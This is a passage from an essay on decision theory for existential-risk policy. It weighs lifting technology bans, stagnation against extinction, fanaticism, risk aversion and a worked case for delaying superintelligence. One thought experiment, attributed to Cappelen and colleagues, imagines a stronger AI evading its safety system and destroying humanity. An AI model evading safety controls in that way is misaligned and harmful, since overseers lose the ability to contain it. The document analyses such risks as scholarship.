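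### Why the difference is less certain than either risk

Suppose lifting a ban would lower the risk of permanent stagnation by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points and raise the risk of technological catastrophe by 0.2 to 0.8 points. If we count both outcomes as total losses for now, the best case is a net gain of 0.8 points (1.0 − 0.2) and the worst is a net loss of 0.7 (0.1 − 0.8). The range for the net effect is 1.5 points wide, which is the sum of the widths of the two original ranges (0.9 and 0.6).

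The difference is also much smaller than the risks themselves. The midpoints of the two ranges are 0.55 and 0.50, so the central estimate is a gain of 0.05 points. If either midpoint is off by slightly more than a tenth of its value, the gain could become a loss.

The general rule for the variance, a measure of uncertainty, is

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2Cov(*A*, *B*)

The uncertainties add even though one quantity is subtracted from the other. The last term, the covariance, is zero if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, the covariance is positive and the difference can be more certain than either estimate.

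### Testing the answer

The simplest check is to find the break-even value of each input while keeping the others at their central estimates.

| Input | Central estimate | Plausible range | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnation risk removed | 0.55 points | 0.1 to 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Catastrophe risk added | 0.50 points | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Value of a stagnant future, compared with success | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.09 |

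All three break-even values are well within the plausible ranges, so the case for lifting the ban is fragile. It fails if a stagnant future is worth even a tenth as much as success. If lifting the ban added only 0.01 to 0.05 points of catastrophe risk, no combination of values from the two risk ranges would change the decision.

The next check is to vary related inputs together, because changing one at a time can mislead when the same fact affects several of them. A more powerful technology would probably do more to end stagnation and also be more dangerous. Lifting the ban loses 0.1 points if both effects are at the bottom of their ranges and gains 0.2 if both are at the top. The width of the range for the net effect shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.3, and lifting the ban is worthwhile once both effects are more than a third of the way up their ranges.

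Careless government, by contrast, makes accidents more likely and may also waste the technology's benefits, so a high risk of catastrophe would go with a small reduction in stagnation. In that case the full range, from a loss of 0.7 to a gain of 0.8, is realistic.

If the answer still depends on uncertain inputs, the last check is what people could learn that would change it. Suppose every value in each range is equally likely. If the government could learn exactly how much stagnation risk lifting the ban would remove, it would lift the ban only when that figure was above 0.50 points, and its expected gain would rise from 0.05 points to about 0.14. If it instead learned exactly how much catastrophe risk lifting the ban would add, its expected gain would rise to about 0.10. Learning the stagnation figure is worth more, but that figure depends on centuries of future politics, while laboratory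 tests might reveal something about the catastrophe figure.

Evidence available soon may not resolve much of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 22 participants to find questions, answerable by 2030, whose answers would most change their minds about AI. On average, the answer to one of the best questions would narrow the roughly 20-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about one point. A government that delays a decision in the hope of agreement should first ask what evidence would produce that agreement.

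### One probability or a range?

Some philosophers think a rational person should always be able to express uncertainty as a single probability. Others think evidence this poor supports only a range of probabilities, known as an imprecise probability. The table applies decision rules for both single probabilities and ranges to the ban, again treating stagnation as a total loss and the value of keeping the ban as fixed.

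| Rule | Result | Lift the ban? |
|---|---|---|
| Average, with every value in each range equally likely | Gain of 0.05 points | Yes |
| Average, with every proportional change equally likely | Loss of 0.04 points | No |
| Choose the option with the better worst case | Lifting the ban could lose 0.7 points | No |
| Keep the largest possible mistake as small as possible | Lifting could be 0.7 points worse than keeping, and keeping could be 0.8 worse than lifting | Yes |
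| Reject an option only if another is better throughout the range | Neither is better throughout | Either is allowed |

A single average always gives an answer, but critics object that the answer may depend on an arbitrary choice. In the second row, the stagnation effect is as likely to be between 0.1 and 0.2 as between 0.5 and 1.0, because each range is a doubling. This assumption is natural when estimates differ by a factor of ten, and it reverses the decision.

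Combining the views of different people raises the same problem. The ordinary average of the 20% and the 0.12% in the debate about AI is about 10%. The geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is about 1.5%. If the highest acceptable risk is 6%, we would refuse the technology using the ordinary average and accept it using the geometric mean.

Ranges avoid false precision, but the rules for using them have faults. The worst-case rule uses only the most pessimistic value, so following it would mean rejecting a likely large benefit because of a small possible loss. The rule of keeping the largest possible mistake small depends on both ends of the range, which are often the numbers people have thought about least. If lifting the ban could remove at most 0.85 points of stagnation risk instead of 1.0, this rule would mean keeping the ban.

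The rule in the last row is more modest, but it often allows every option. Elga objected to this in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). Suppose someone thinks an event has a probability somewhere between 10% and 80%. One bet pays her $15 if the event happens and costs her $10 if it doesn't. A second bet costs her $10 if it happens and pays her $15 if it doesn't. Each bet looks good at some probabilities in her range and bad at others, so the rule lets her refuse both, even though taking both would earn her $5 for certain. She could avoid this by planning for the two bets together, but people making real decisions rarely know which decisions will follow.

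A single probability is still useful for finding out what one's best guess implies. But if the answer changes with the method of averaging, the estimates don't support either option, and the choice has to rest on something else.

### Cluelessness about distant effects

Every action has effects that nobody can foresee. Helping someone across a road delays a few drivers, which changes when they get home and perhaps which children they have, and one of those children might become a tyrant. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves argues that this is no reason to worry, because refusing to help is just as likely to produce a tyrant and the two possibilities cancel out. The serious problem, which she calls complex cluelessness, arises when there are particular reasons to expect good effects, other reasons to expect bad ones, and no way to weigh them.

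Preventing AI accidents may be an example. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because no disaster happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI evades the safety system and destroys humanity. Losing the city might have led to a ban that saved everyone else, but that ban might also have become permanent and left humanity stagnating. These effects are all plausible, and nobody knows how large they are. Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing any one accident may barely change the chance of a ban.

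Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) extends the problem by comparing a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria with one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. The nets save more lives, but saving lives also affects population and economic growth, which could raise or lower the risk of extinction. If these distant effects are large enough and the reasonable range of probabilities is wide enough, neither charity is better throughout the range. Under the rule in the last row of the table, someone who cares equally about people at all times would then have no duty to prefer the bed nets. Most people find this hard to accept, and some will see it as a reason to reject the rule.

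In essays on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that people are unaware of many possible consequences of their actions and understand others only vaguely. A list of scenarios can include a row for "anything else", as Ord's does for unforeseen human-made dangers, but a decision depends on how acting changes the risk in that row. If lifting the ban might raise or lower an unforeseen risk by one point, the net effect in the example could be anything from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.8.

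One reply is that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out like the drivers' delays. DiGiovanni doubts this, because the possibilities people notice are not a fair sample of all the possibilities. Someone who has spent years studying the dangers of AI, for instance, may have missed many of its benefits. This doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't favour a halt, because a worldwide ban lasting decades would have unforeseen effects too.

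### When the most optimistic estimate decides

Even good estimates can lead to bad decisions when several people can each act alone. Suppose five developers could each release a technology, and each independently judges whether it would do more good than harm, with a 70% chance of being right. If the technology is harmful, a single developer would release it 30% of the time. With five developers, the chance that at least one releases it rises to 83% (1 − 0.7⁵), even if none of them is selfish or reckless. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

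| Who decides | A harmful technology gets released | A beneficial technology gets released |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 30% | 70% |
| Any one of five | 83% | 99.8% |
| A majority of five | 16% | 84% |
| All five together | 0.2% | 17% |

Their proposed correction, the principle of conformity, is that people in this position should be less willing to act alone, so that the result is closer to what the group would choose together. The developers could share their evidence and follow a majority vote, or agree to obey an institution that decides for them all. The last row shows the opposite mistake. If every developer has a veto, the most pessimistic one decides for everyone, and humanity loses most beneficial technologies. A treaty that required unanimous consent to end a halt could cause stagnation in this way.

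Developers who can't communicate can still correct for the problem. Each should decide as if the other four had chosen against release, because its decision makes a difference only in that case. Suppose the technology was equally likely to be beneficial or harmful to begin with. A developer whose own assessment is favourable would then think the technology had a 70% chance of being beneficial. But if the other four assessments were unfavourable, the chance is only about 7%, so the developer should hold back. The correction is smaller if the others are also holding back out of caution, because their inaction is then weaker evidence that their assessments were unfavourable.

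Conformity can overrule a lone actor who is right, and a vote adds little if all five developers rely on the same faulty test. It also requires each developer to give up a possible lead over competitors who may not do the same. Without a binding agreement, a developer who shares the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% will go ahead under a 6% risk limit, even if all the others think the risk is 20%.

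## Where expected-value reasoning fails and what could replace it

People who agree on every probability still need a rule for choosing. The usual rule is to maximise expected value, but this can make a decision depend on extremely unlikely outcomes. It also ignores how averse people are to risk and whether they agreed to bear it. Philosophers and policy researchers have proposed several alternatives.

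One example shows where the rules disagree. Suppose a government must decide whether to lift a ban on a technology. If it keeps the ban, humanity has a 97% chance of success and a 3% chance of permanent stagnation. If it lifts the ban, the risk of stagnation disappears, but the technology has a 2% chance of killing everyone, which leaves a 98% chance of success. As before, success is worth 1, extinction 0 and stagnation *s*. Lifting the ban changes the probabilities by the amounts in the earlier table of probability differences, so the government again maximizes expected value by lifting it if *s* is below one third.

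### Pascal's mugging

Maximising expected value can lead to fanaticism, which means letting a tiny probability of an enormous gain or loss outweigh any likely, moderate outcome. In a dialogue that Bostrom published in 2009, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. Pascal is almost sure that the man is lying, but he hands over the wallet because he maximises expected value, and a large enough reward makes up for any probability above zero. Eliezer Yudkowsky had named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007.

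The natural reply that bigger promises deserve less belief works less well against Balfour's case in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, where the size of the reward comes from research on humanity's future instead of the mugger's claims. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal's that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. The stranger says that the only company close to a vaccine is a brewery that is £2 short on its electricity bill, so buying the stranger a pint of its beer would save humanity. The descendant gives the plague a probability of one in a billion, and gives the rest of the story a probability of one in a million if the plague is real.

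Their combined probability is one in a quadrillion. But if humanity survives, about ten quadrillion more people could live on Earth over the next billion years, so the pint saves ten lives on average. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out before then. That reduces the benefit to a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days (the dialogue mistakenly gives 200), which is still far more than a pint is worth.

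The mugger then warns Pascal that he will spend the rest of his life making sacrifices for the future of humanity, because every action carries some existential risk. If he drives past a diplomatic building on his way to the shops, he might crash into an envoy who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers that going to the other shop carries equally remote dangers. But the two risks are unlikely to be exactly equal, and by the dialogue's figures a difference of one in a quadrillion would matter more than price or convenience.

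### The price of avoiding fanaticism

The alternatives to expected value also have serious drawbacks in such cases. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying man with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives a 99.9% chance of ten years. Each further exchange multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every exchange looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them the man has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting any extra years, and he dies that night.

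Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for valuing uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Under a reckless theory, which is nearly the same as a fanatical one, a person should give up a sure thing for an arbitrarily small chance of something sufficiently good. Under a timid theory, a person should at some point refuse to accept a slightly lower chance of winning, however much larger the prize. Under a non-transitive theory, each prospect in a series can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

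The simplest timid theory puts an upper limit on value. Near the limit, more years or more lives add almost nothing, so no larger prize can make up for a slightly lower chance of getting it. But events far away can then change what people should do here. If enough good things happened long ago in distant galaxies, the universe might already be close to the limit, and rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would hardly matter.

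Timid theories can also conflict with our judgments about choices that look easy. A prospect with a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 0.1% chance of saving 999 seems much better than a 10% chance of saving 1,000. If each step like this multiplies the lives saved in the likely case by ten and subtracts one in the unlikely case, 1,000 steps lead to a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number and a 0.1% chance of saving nobody. Under a timid theory, this may be no better than the original 10% chance of saving 1,000, even though every step seemed an improvement.

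Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) concludes from difficulties like these that fanaticism is the more plausible view. He argues that people who reject it must turn down attractive trade-offs and let their rankings of prospects depend on remote events they cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt. They must also either rank prospects with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. In many cases, they must even reject rankings that they already know they would accept if they learned more.

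These are strong reasons to doubt timid theories, but reckless theories are also hard to accept. Beckstead and Thomas show that under a reckless theory, any chance of an infinite reward, however small, is better than any guaranteed finite one. Even someone who is unsure which theory of value is right will be reckless if she weighs the theories by expected utility and gives recklessness any credence at all.

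A different response is to stop treating any formal theory as binding. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a philosophy blog post on the devil's offers, argues that it is not irrational to use decision theory where it helps and ignore it where it leads to paradox. This is a good description of what most people do. But it gives no guidance on when decision theory stops working, so people who dislike an answer can always claim that it has.

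An upper limit on value can change the answer in the ban example even though neither risk is tiny. Suppose a stagnant future contains ten trillion lives and a successful one contains a billion times as many. If every life counts equally, *s* is a billionth and the government should lift the ban, but if value levels off so that ten trillion lives have half the maximum value, *s* is about 0.5 and the government should keep the ban.

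### When both risks are existential

Fanaticism affects the choice between two existential risks less than these stories might suggest. If stagnation and extinction would destroy the same future, the size of that future cancels out of the comparison. If a successful future is worth *V*, lifting the ban is worth 0.98*V* and keeping it is worth 0.97*V*, so lifting it is better whether *V* is a billion lives or 10⁵⁰. If stagnation preserves part of the value, the comparison also depends on the fraction preserved, but still not on *V*.

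The problem returns if just one option has a remote chance of a far larger gain or loss. When *s* is 0.5, keeping the ban is better by 0.005. If lifting it also had a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a future ten million times as good as ordinary success, that would add 0.01 and reverse the decision. An equal chance of a future ten million times as bad would reverse it again. The government would then have to work out which possibility was slightly more likely, and it has no evidence about either.

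The problem also arises when people weigh an existential risk against ordinary losses, because only one side of the comparison includes humanity's future. By Balfour's figure of ten quadrillion future lives, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a trillion is worth 10,000 lives. Lowering it by one in ten million is worth a billion lives, so someone who maximised expected value would let nearly a billion people die to achieve that. The arithmetic is the same as in the ban example, but this conclusion depends entirely on the estimated number of future lives, so it deserves much less trust.

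### Ignoring small probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton has defended treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero, which would let Pascal refuse to hand over his wallet in the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging. Beckstead and Thomas trace the idea to a letter that the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1714.

The effect of ignoring probabilities below a threshold depends on how people divide up time. If the threshold is one in 10,000, a government that applied the rule one year at a time would never act on an extinction risk of one in 20,000 a year. Over 10,000 years, that same annual risk amounts to a 39% chance of extinction.

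Dividing outcomes too finely creates a similar difficulty. A 50% chance of ten more happy years is above any sensible threshold, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each extremely improbable. Someone who treated each way as a separate outcome would ignore all of them and be indifferent to the ten years. Beckstead and Thomas propose a fix called tail discounting, in which a person sets aside the very best and very worst outcomes, up to a small total probability at each end, and uses them only to break ties. They think this is easier to defend than ignoring individual outcomes, but that it still leads to an especially extreme form of timidity.

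The philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that people who ignore small probabilities are vulnerable to money pumps, sequences of trades that each seem worthwhile but together leave a person worse off. Suppose someone ignores probabilities below one in 1,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of receiving a ticket with a one-in-500 chance of saving a million lives. Her overall chance of saving the million is one in 5,000, so she ignores it and pays a small fee now to exchange the ticket, if it comes, for one that will certainly save a single life. If the ticket comes, the chance of saving the million rises to one in 500, which she no longer ignores, so she pays again to change back and has spent two fees to end up with the original ticket. If the ticket doesn't come, she has still lost the first fee.

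The rule of ignoring very small probabilities also discourages people from acting together. If a million campaigners each have a one-in-a-million chance of changing a government's decision about a ban, each will stay at home, even though the campaign might well have succeeded.

For the government itself, risks of 2% and 3% are far above any plausible threshold, so it should decide as it would under expected value and lift the ban if *s* is below one third.

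### The precautionary principle

Under a typical strong version of the precautionary principle, nobody should take an action that might cause serious harm without good evidence that it is safe. Many people find this attractive for technologies that could kill everyone, since humanity could not learn from such a mistake.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that doing nothing often risks serious harm too, in which case the strong principle forbids every option. He thinks it seems to offer guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. In the ban example, the principle rules out lifting the ban because that might cause extinction. If permanent stagnation counts as a serious harm, it also rules out keeping the ban. Someone who thinks the principle clearly supports a halt has probably overlooked the risk of stagnation.

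Several philosophers have proposed narrower versions to avoid this result. Stephen Gardiner would choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad only when nobody has reliable probabilities, the other options have unacceptable possible outcomes, and the people choosing care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. Without these conditions, the rule would require the government to keep the ban whenever stagnation is better than extinction, even if lifting it had only a one-in-a-billion chance of killing anyone. Gardiner's version doesn't apply to the example, because the probabilities are known and anyone who values success far above stagnation cares a great deal about gains above the minimum.

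Daniel Steel adds a consistency requirement that no version of the precautionary principle may justify a precaution it would also forbid. If any possible existential catastrophe is enough to forbid an action, the ban fails this test because it might cause stagnation. If only possible extinction is enough, the ban passes and the government should keep it. Consistency removes the paralysis, but the answer then depends on which harms count, and deciding that again requires a judgement about how bad stagnation would be.

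### Comparing one risk with another

John Graham and Jonathan Wiener give a more practical method in *Risk versus Risk* (1995). In their terms, the target risk is the danger that a policy aims to reduce, and a countervailing risk is any danger that the policy creates or increases. They advise decision-makers to compare the two by probability, the kind of harm, the number of people affected, the quality of the evidence, and who would bear the harm and when. They also recommend looking for a "risk-superior" option, one that lowers both.

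In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) also call on researchers who study existential risk to examine "response risk", the danger from efforts to prevent a catastrophe. One of their examples is spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. The particles might do little direct harm, but if a war or volcanic eruption disabled the system for long enough, the warming it had been holding back would arrive all at once.

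In the ban example, stagnation is the more probable danger, which counts in favour of lifting the ban. But extinction would kill everyone alive, while stagnation would mostly deprive people not yet born, and the evidence about stagnation is weaker. Graham and Wiener give no formula for combining these considerations, so their method does not settle which of the two original options is better.

It does encourage the government to look for a third option. Cremer and Kemp ask, for example, why humanity could not develop defences against asteroids and supervolcanoes without also developing every dangerous technology. If a programme of licensed research cut the risk of stagnation from 3% to 1% and added half a percentage point of extinction risk, humanity's chance of success would be 98.5%. The programme would be better than lifting the ban completely, whatever the value of stagnation, *s*, and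 better than keeping the ban as long as *s* was below three quarters.

### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Some philosophers think that a reasonable person can care about risk itself, not only about averages. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes a birdwatcher who can visit a reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve has the higher average, 50, but choosing the first seems perfectly rational. Diminishing enjoyment cannot explain this choice, because she enjoys every new species as much as the last.

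Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows for such preferences. The calculation begins with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it. Expected utility multiplies each improvement by the probability *p* of getting at least that much. Buchak multiplies it by *r*(*p*), where the function *r* represents the person's attitude to risk. For three outcomes with utilities *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃, from worst to best, the total is

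*u*₁ + *r*(*p*₂ + *p*₃)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*p*₃)(*u*₃ − *u*₂)

If *r*(*p*) is *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) is *p*^1.5, an even chance of an improvement counts as about 35%, so the second reserve is worth about 35 birds and the birdwatcher should take the certain 49. Mogensen (2024) reports in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future* that Buchak considers it reasonable to give the worse half of the possible outcomes up to about five times as much weight as the better half. At that limit, an even chance counts as one sixth.

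Risk-weighting does not prevent fanaticism. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, a prize with utility *u* and probability *p* is worth *r*(*p*) × *u*, which has no upper limit unless *u* does. If *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5, a one-in-a-million chance counts as one in a billion, so the mugger only has to promise a thousand times as much utility.

In the ban example, keeping the ban is worth *s* + *r*(0.97)(1 − *s*) and lifting it is worth *r*(0.98). If *r*(*p*) is *p*^1.5, the government should lift the ban when *s* is below 33.2%. Raising the power to about 2.6, which matches Buchak's limit, lowers the threshold to 32.8%. Even strong risk aversion barely changes the threshold, because stagnation and extinction are both improbable and *r* increases their weights by nearly the same factor.

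Risk aversion matters much more when one option is nearly certain. If refusing a technology leads to certain stagnation worth a tenth as much as success, then under expected value humanity should accept the technology at any extinction risk below 90%. That threshold falls to 78% if the probability of success, *p*, is weighted as *p*^1.5, and to 59% at Buchak's limit.

### Can risk aversion favour extinction?

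Pettigrew applies Buchak's theory to the future of humanity. His model has four possible futures, each valued in years of extraordinarily good life. The last column gives each future's weight if *r*(*p*) is *p*^1.5, calculated from his figures.

| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% | About 98.5% |
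| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

A donor can lower the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, which would make the other three futures proportionally more probable. The happy future is 100 times as probable as the miserable one, so the donation's expected value is about a billion good years of life.

The risk function reverses the comparison. It divides the weight of the happy future by more than 300 and raises the weight of the miserable future by half, so the miserable future now counts nearly five times as much as the happy one. Making both more probable therefore does more harm than good. A donor with this attitude to risk should rank doing nothing above helping humanity survive, and rank supporting a charity that works towards a peaceful end for humanity above both.

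Pettigrew finds that the result holds for any initial probability of extinction if the power is at least 1.5, but by his formulas it fails if the power is below about 1.4. At a power of 1.5, it also fails if the chance of the miserable future is one in 25 million instead of one in ten million, and nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of three. The published version of the paper presents the result as a challenge to longtermism, not as a reason to hasten extinction.

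Pettigrew also argues that even people who don't mind risk should choose cautiously for others. Buchak holds that anyone choosing for a person whose attitude to risk is unknown should assume the most risk-averse attitude within reason. Pettigrew prefers a weaker rule that gives extra weight to the more cautious of the people affected. In his example, the leader of eight roped climbers must decide whether to continue towards a summit and risk serious injury to all of them. Five would want to continue and three would want to turn back, but she can't consult them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. Since most people are risk-averse, he infers that those who decide for future generations should be too.

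Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, give a different reason for the leader to turn back in the climbing case. They argue that going on would expose people to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a consenting patient without knowing her general attitude to risk. Under Pettigrew's rule, the surgeon might have to refuse because the patient could be cautious.

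Choices about the distant future also affect which people will exist and how they feel about risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a woman who could have a child in her twenties, with an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life, or a different child in her thirties, who would certainly have a satisfactory one. The earlier child would grow up cautious and the later one risk-loving. If she defers to the attitude of the child she has, either choice will have been wrong, because each child's attitude favors the other option.

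Mogensen raises a problem about how to combine people's attitudes to risk. Suppose two equally risk-averse people each face a lottery under either of two policies, and both prefer their lottery under the first. Suppose also that, whichever ticket is drawn, the two policies produce the same amounts of welfare and differ only in who gets which amount. Calculating total welfare and then adjusting it for risk gives the policies the same value, which disregards both people's preference for the first. Respecting their attitudes requires calculating each person's risk-adjusted prospects and then combining them. But someone who will exist only in some possible futures has no such prospects to combine. Pettigrew adjusts total welfare instead, so his calculation does not express respect for anyone's attitude to risk.

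These replies don't address a donor who is simply risk-averse. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh answer that she should work directly against lasting totalitarianism, war and factory farming. They argue that, for a given reduction in the chance of a miserable future, making good futures more likely is better than making extinction more likely, whatever her attitude to risk. They also doubt that humanity would ever end itself voluntarily, so people trying to hasten its end would have to use violence, which might make a miserable future more likely. This is a convincing argument against trying to hasten extinction, but it doesn't restore the case for preventing extinction regardless of what kind of future would follow.

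Miserable futures can also matter in the ban example. Let *s* be 0.1, and suppose that lifting the ban might lead to a future as bad as success is good. Under expected value, the government should keep the ban if the chance of getting this future in place of success is more than 0.35%. At Buchak's limit the threshold is 0.34%, so the estimate of this chance matters far more than the attitude to risk.

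### Consent and legitimacy

All of these rules are for a decision-maker who chooses on behalf of everyone. Cremer and Kemp question who should have that power. They argue much research on existential risk takes a "techno-utopian approach", which puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress in the same category as nuclear extinction. They suspect most people would reject this comparison, and cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family of theories the approach draws on.

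Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to discuss which risks humanity should take, and a wider public to approve the policies that experts recommend. They argue that diverse groups make fewer mistakes, and that voters are unlikely to accept plans that might kill many of them. If they are right, an analyst who sets *s* close to zero is settling a question that the public should decide, and the number makes a personal judgement look objective. Cremer and Kemp also warn that governments use extreme threats to justify extreme powers, as when the threat of nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. The warning applies equally to the powers needed to enforce a worldwide ban.

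The evidence that democratic procedures would judge these risks accurately is weaker. Citizens' assemblies have done well on questions such as climate policy, where there is a large body of evidence to draw on. No such body of evidence exists for permanent stagnation or extinction, and the public's estimates of extinction risk vary enormously with the wording of the question. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that many people think citizens are far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms. An assembly could therefore be too cautious and cause stagnation by rejecting one risk at a time.

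Consent cannot work as a veto, because refusing a technology also imposes risks on people who did not agree to them. If a government keeps a technology banned, some people may die of diseases it would have cured, and everyone else would bear the risk of stagnation. Future generations cannot consent to either choice. A rule against imposing any serious risk without the consent of everyone affected would forbid both allowing the technology and banning it, as the strong precautionary principle does.

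A weaker version of the objection survives, because many people think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. A government might therefore give extra weight to a catastrophe that it would help to cause. When *s* is 0.1, lifting the ban avoids an expected loss of 0.027 from stagnation and adds one of 0.02 from extinction. The government should then keep the ban if it counts the harm it causes as at least 35% worse than an equal harm it fails to prevent. But it isn't clear that the government would cause only the harm from extinction, since it keeps the ban by using force to stop developers, whereas lifting the ban allows them to take a risk.

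Under a democratic procedure, whether the ban stays depends on what the voters value. If the members of an assembly accept the probabilities and maximise expected value, those who put *s* below one third will vote to lift the ban and the rest will vote to keep it. If most of them think a fair and sustainable plateau is worth half as much as success, the ban stays, even if their expert advisers think it is worth a billionth as much. Voters who prefer a different decision rule may use a different threshold, so people must still decide how to weigh risks under a fair procedure. A national assembly also gives no vote to foreigners or to future people, who would bear most of the loss if it chose wrongly.

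## A worked decision on delaying superintelligence

Suppose developers are ready to launch a superintelligence, and a group of governments controls every computer that could run one. The group can allow the launch, delay it or ban it permanently. The probabilities and values in this example are invented, except those attributed to a named person.

### Setting up the choice

Success is worth 1, extinction from any cause is worth 0, and permanent stagnation is worth 0.1. A launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone. Safety research lowers that risk by 10% a year. Other hazards have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year until a safe launch ends them. Under Binder's deployment rule, the governments should launch once the risk from AI has fallen to about 1%, which takes about 30 years.

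The rule leaves out the possibility that the halt never ends. Suppose that if humanity survives the 30 years, there is a 10% chance that the halt has become permanent.

| Scenario | Launch now | Delay 30 years | Ban permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success (1) | 80% | 86.5% | 0% |
| Technological catastrophe (0) | 20% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Other extinction (0) | 0% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Permanent stagnation (0.1) | 0% | 9.7% | 100% |
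| Expected value | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.10 |

(The middle column adds up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.)

Compared with launching now, the delay lowers the risk from AI by about 19 percentage points and raises the combined risk of stagnation and extinction from other causes by about 13 points. Delaying is better as long as the chance that the halt becomes permanent is below about 19%. If a stagnant future were worth half as much as success, that threshold would rise to 34%. The permanent ban does badly because it replaces a one-in-five chance of losing everything with the certainty of losing nine tenths. It would be better than launching now only if stagnation were worth more than 80% as much as success.

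### Which input changes the answer

At a starting risk of 20%, the deployment rule favours waiting only if the yearly rate of safety progress is more than four times the background hazard. In the example, it is a hundred times the hazard. If the background hazard is 1% a year instead of 0.1%, the rate of safety progress is still ten times the hazard, but the best wait drops to about 8 years. If the risk from AI also falls by only 1% a year, the two rates are equal and the governments should launch now.

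The governments probably won't know whether the background hazard is 0.1% or 1%. If they wait 30 years and the halt is certain to end, the chance of success is 96% at the lower hazard but only 73% at the higher one, which is worse than launching immediately. If they wait 8 years, it is 90% at the lower hazard and 84% at the higher one. If they consider the two hazards equally likely, the best fixed wait is about 14 years, with an average chance of success of 88%.

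### What a pause does in practice

A real halt might not stop everyone, might not end on time, and might change other risks. Some of these problems shorten the best wait in the same way that a higher background hazard does. Each row of the table shows the original example with one change.

| Change | Launch when the risk reaches | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 30 years |
| The background hazard is 1% a year | 9.1% | 8 years |
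| Each year, the halt has a 1% chance of becoming permanent | 9.0% | 8 years |
| Each year, there is a 2% chance that someone evades the halt and launches a system with a 50% risk | 9.1% | 8 years |

Ord thinks people give up too quickly on enforcing a halt. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord recalled how the United States and the Soviet Union proved to each other that they were giving up nuclear bombers by sawing the aircraft in half and pulling the halves apart where the other side's spy planes could see them. For AI, he suggested chips that report their location, physical inspections, or destroying equal amounts of computing capacity on both sides.

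These methods might prevent anyone from training a superintelligence, but they offer less protection once one exists, because a thief can copy a trained model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks that if a company built a very powerful system and then delayed its deployment, the system or the techniques behind it would have a good chance of leaking or being stolen. This is a further reason to doubt Bostrom's advice to reach the capability quickly and pause there.

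Strict enforcement could also make a halt permanent. Matthew Barnett's essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* predicts that demands for regulation will grow as AI improves, and that an indefinite pause may come to seem reasonable. *AI pause will likely backfire* warns that a global government strong enough to enforce a moratorium would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. By the figures in the table, surveillance would bring almost no benefit if it eliminated a 2% yearly risk of evasion but created a 1% yearly risk of making the halt permanent.

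During a halt, companies might also keep making and buying chips. When it ended, developers could quickly train systems far larger than any that safety researchers had studied. Suppose this jump raises the risk by half. A two-year halt would lower the risk from 20% to about 16%, but the jump would then raise it to nearly 25%, higher than it would have been without a halt. Offsetting the jump would take about four years of safety research. After 30 years, the jump would raise the risk only from 1% to 1.5%, so accumulated computing power is mainly a problem for short halts, unless the jump keeps growing with the length of the halt.

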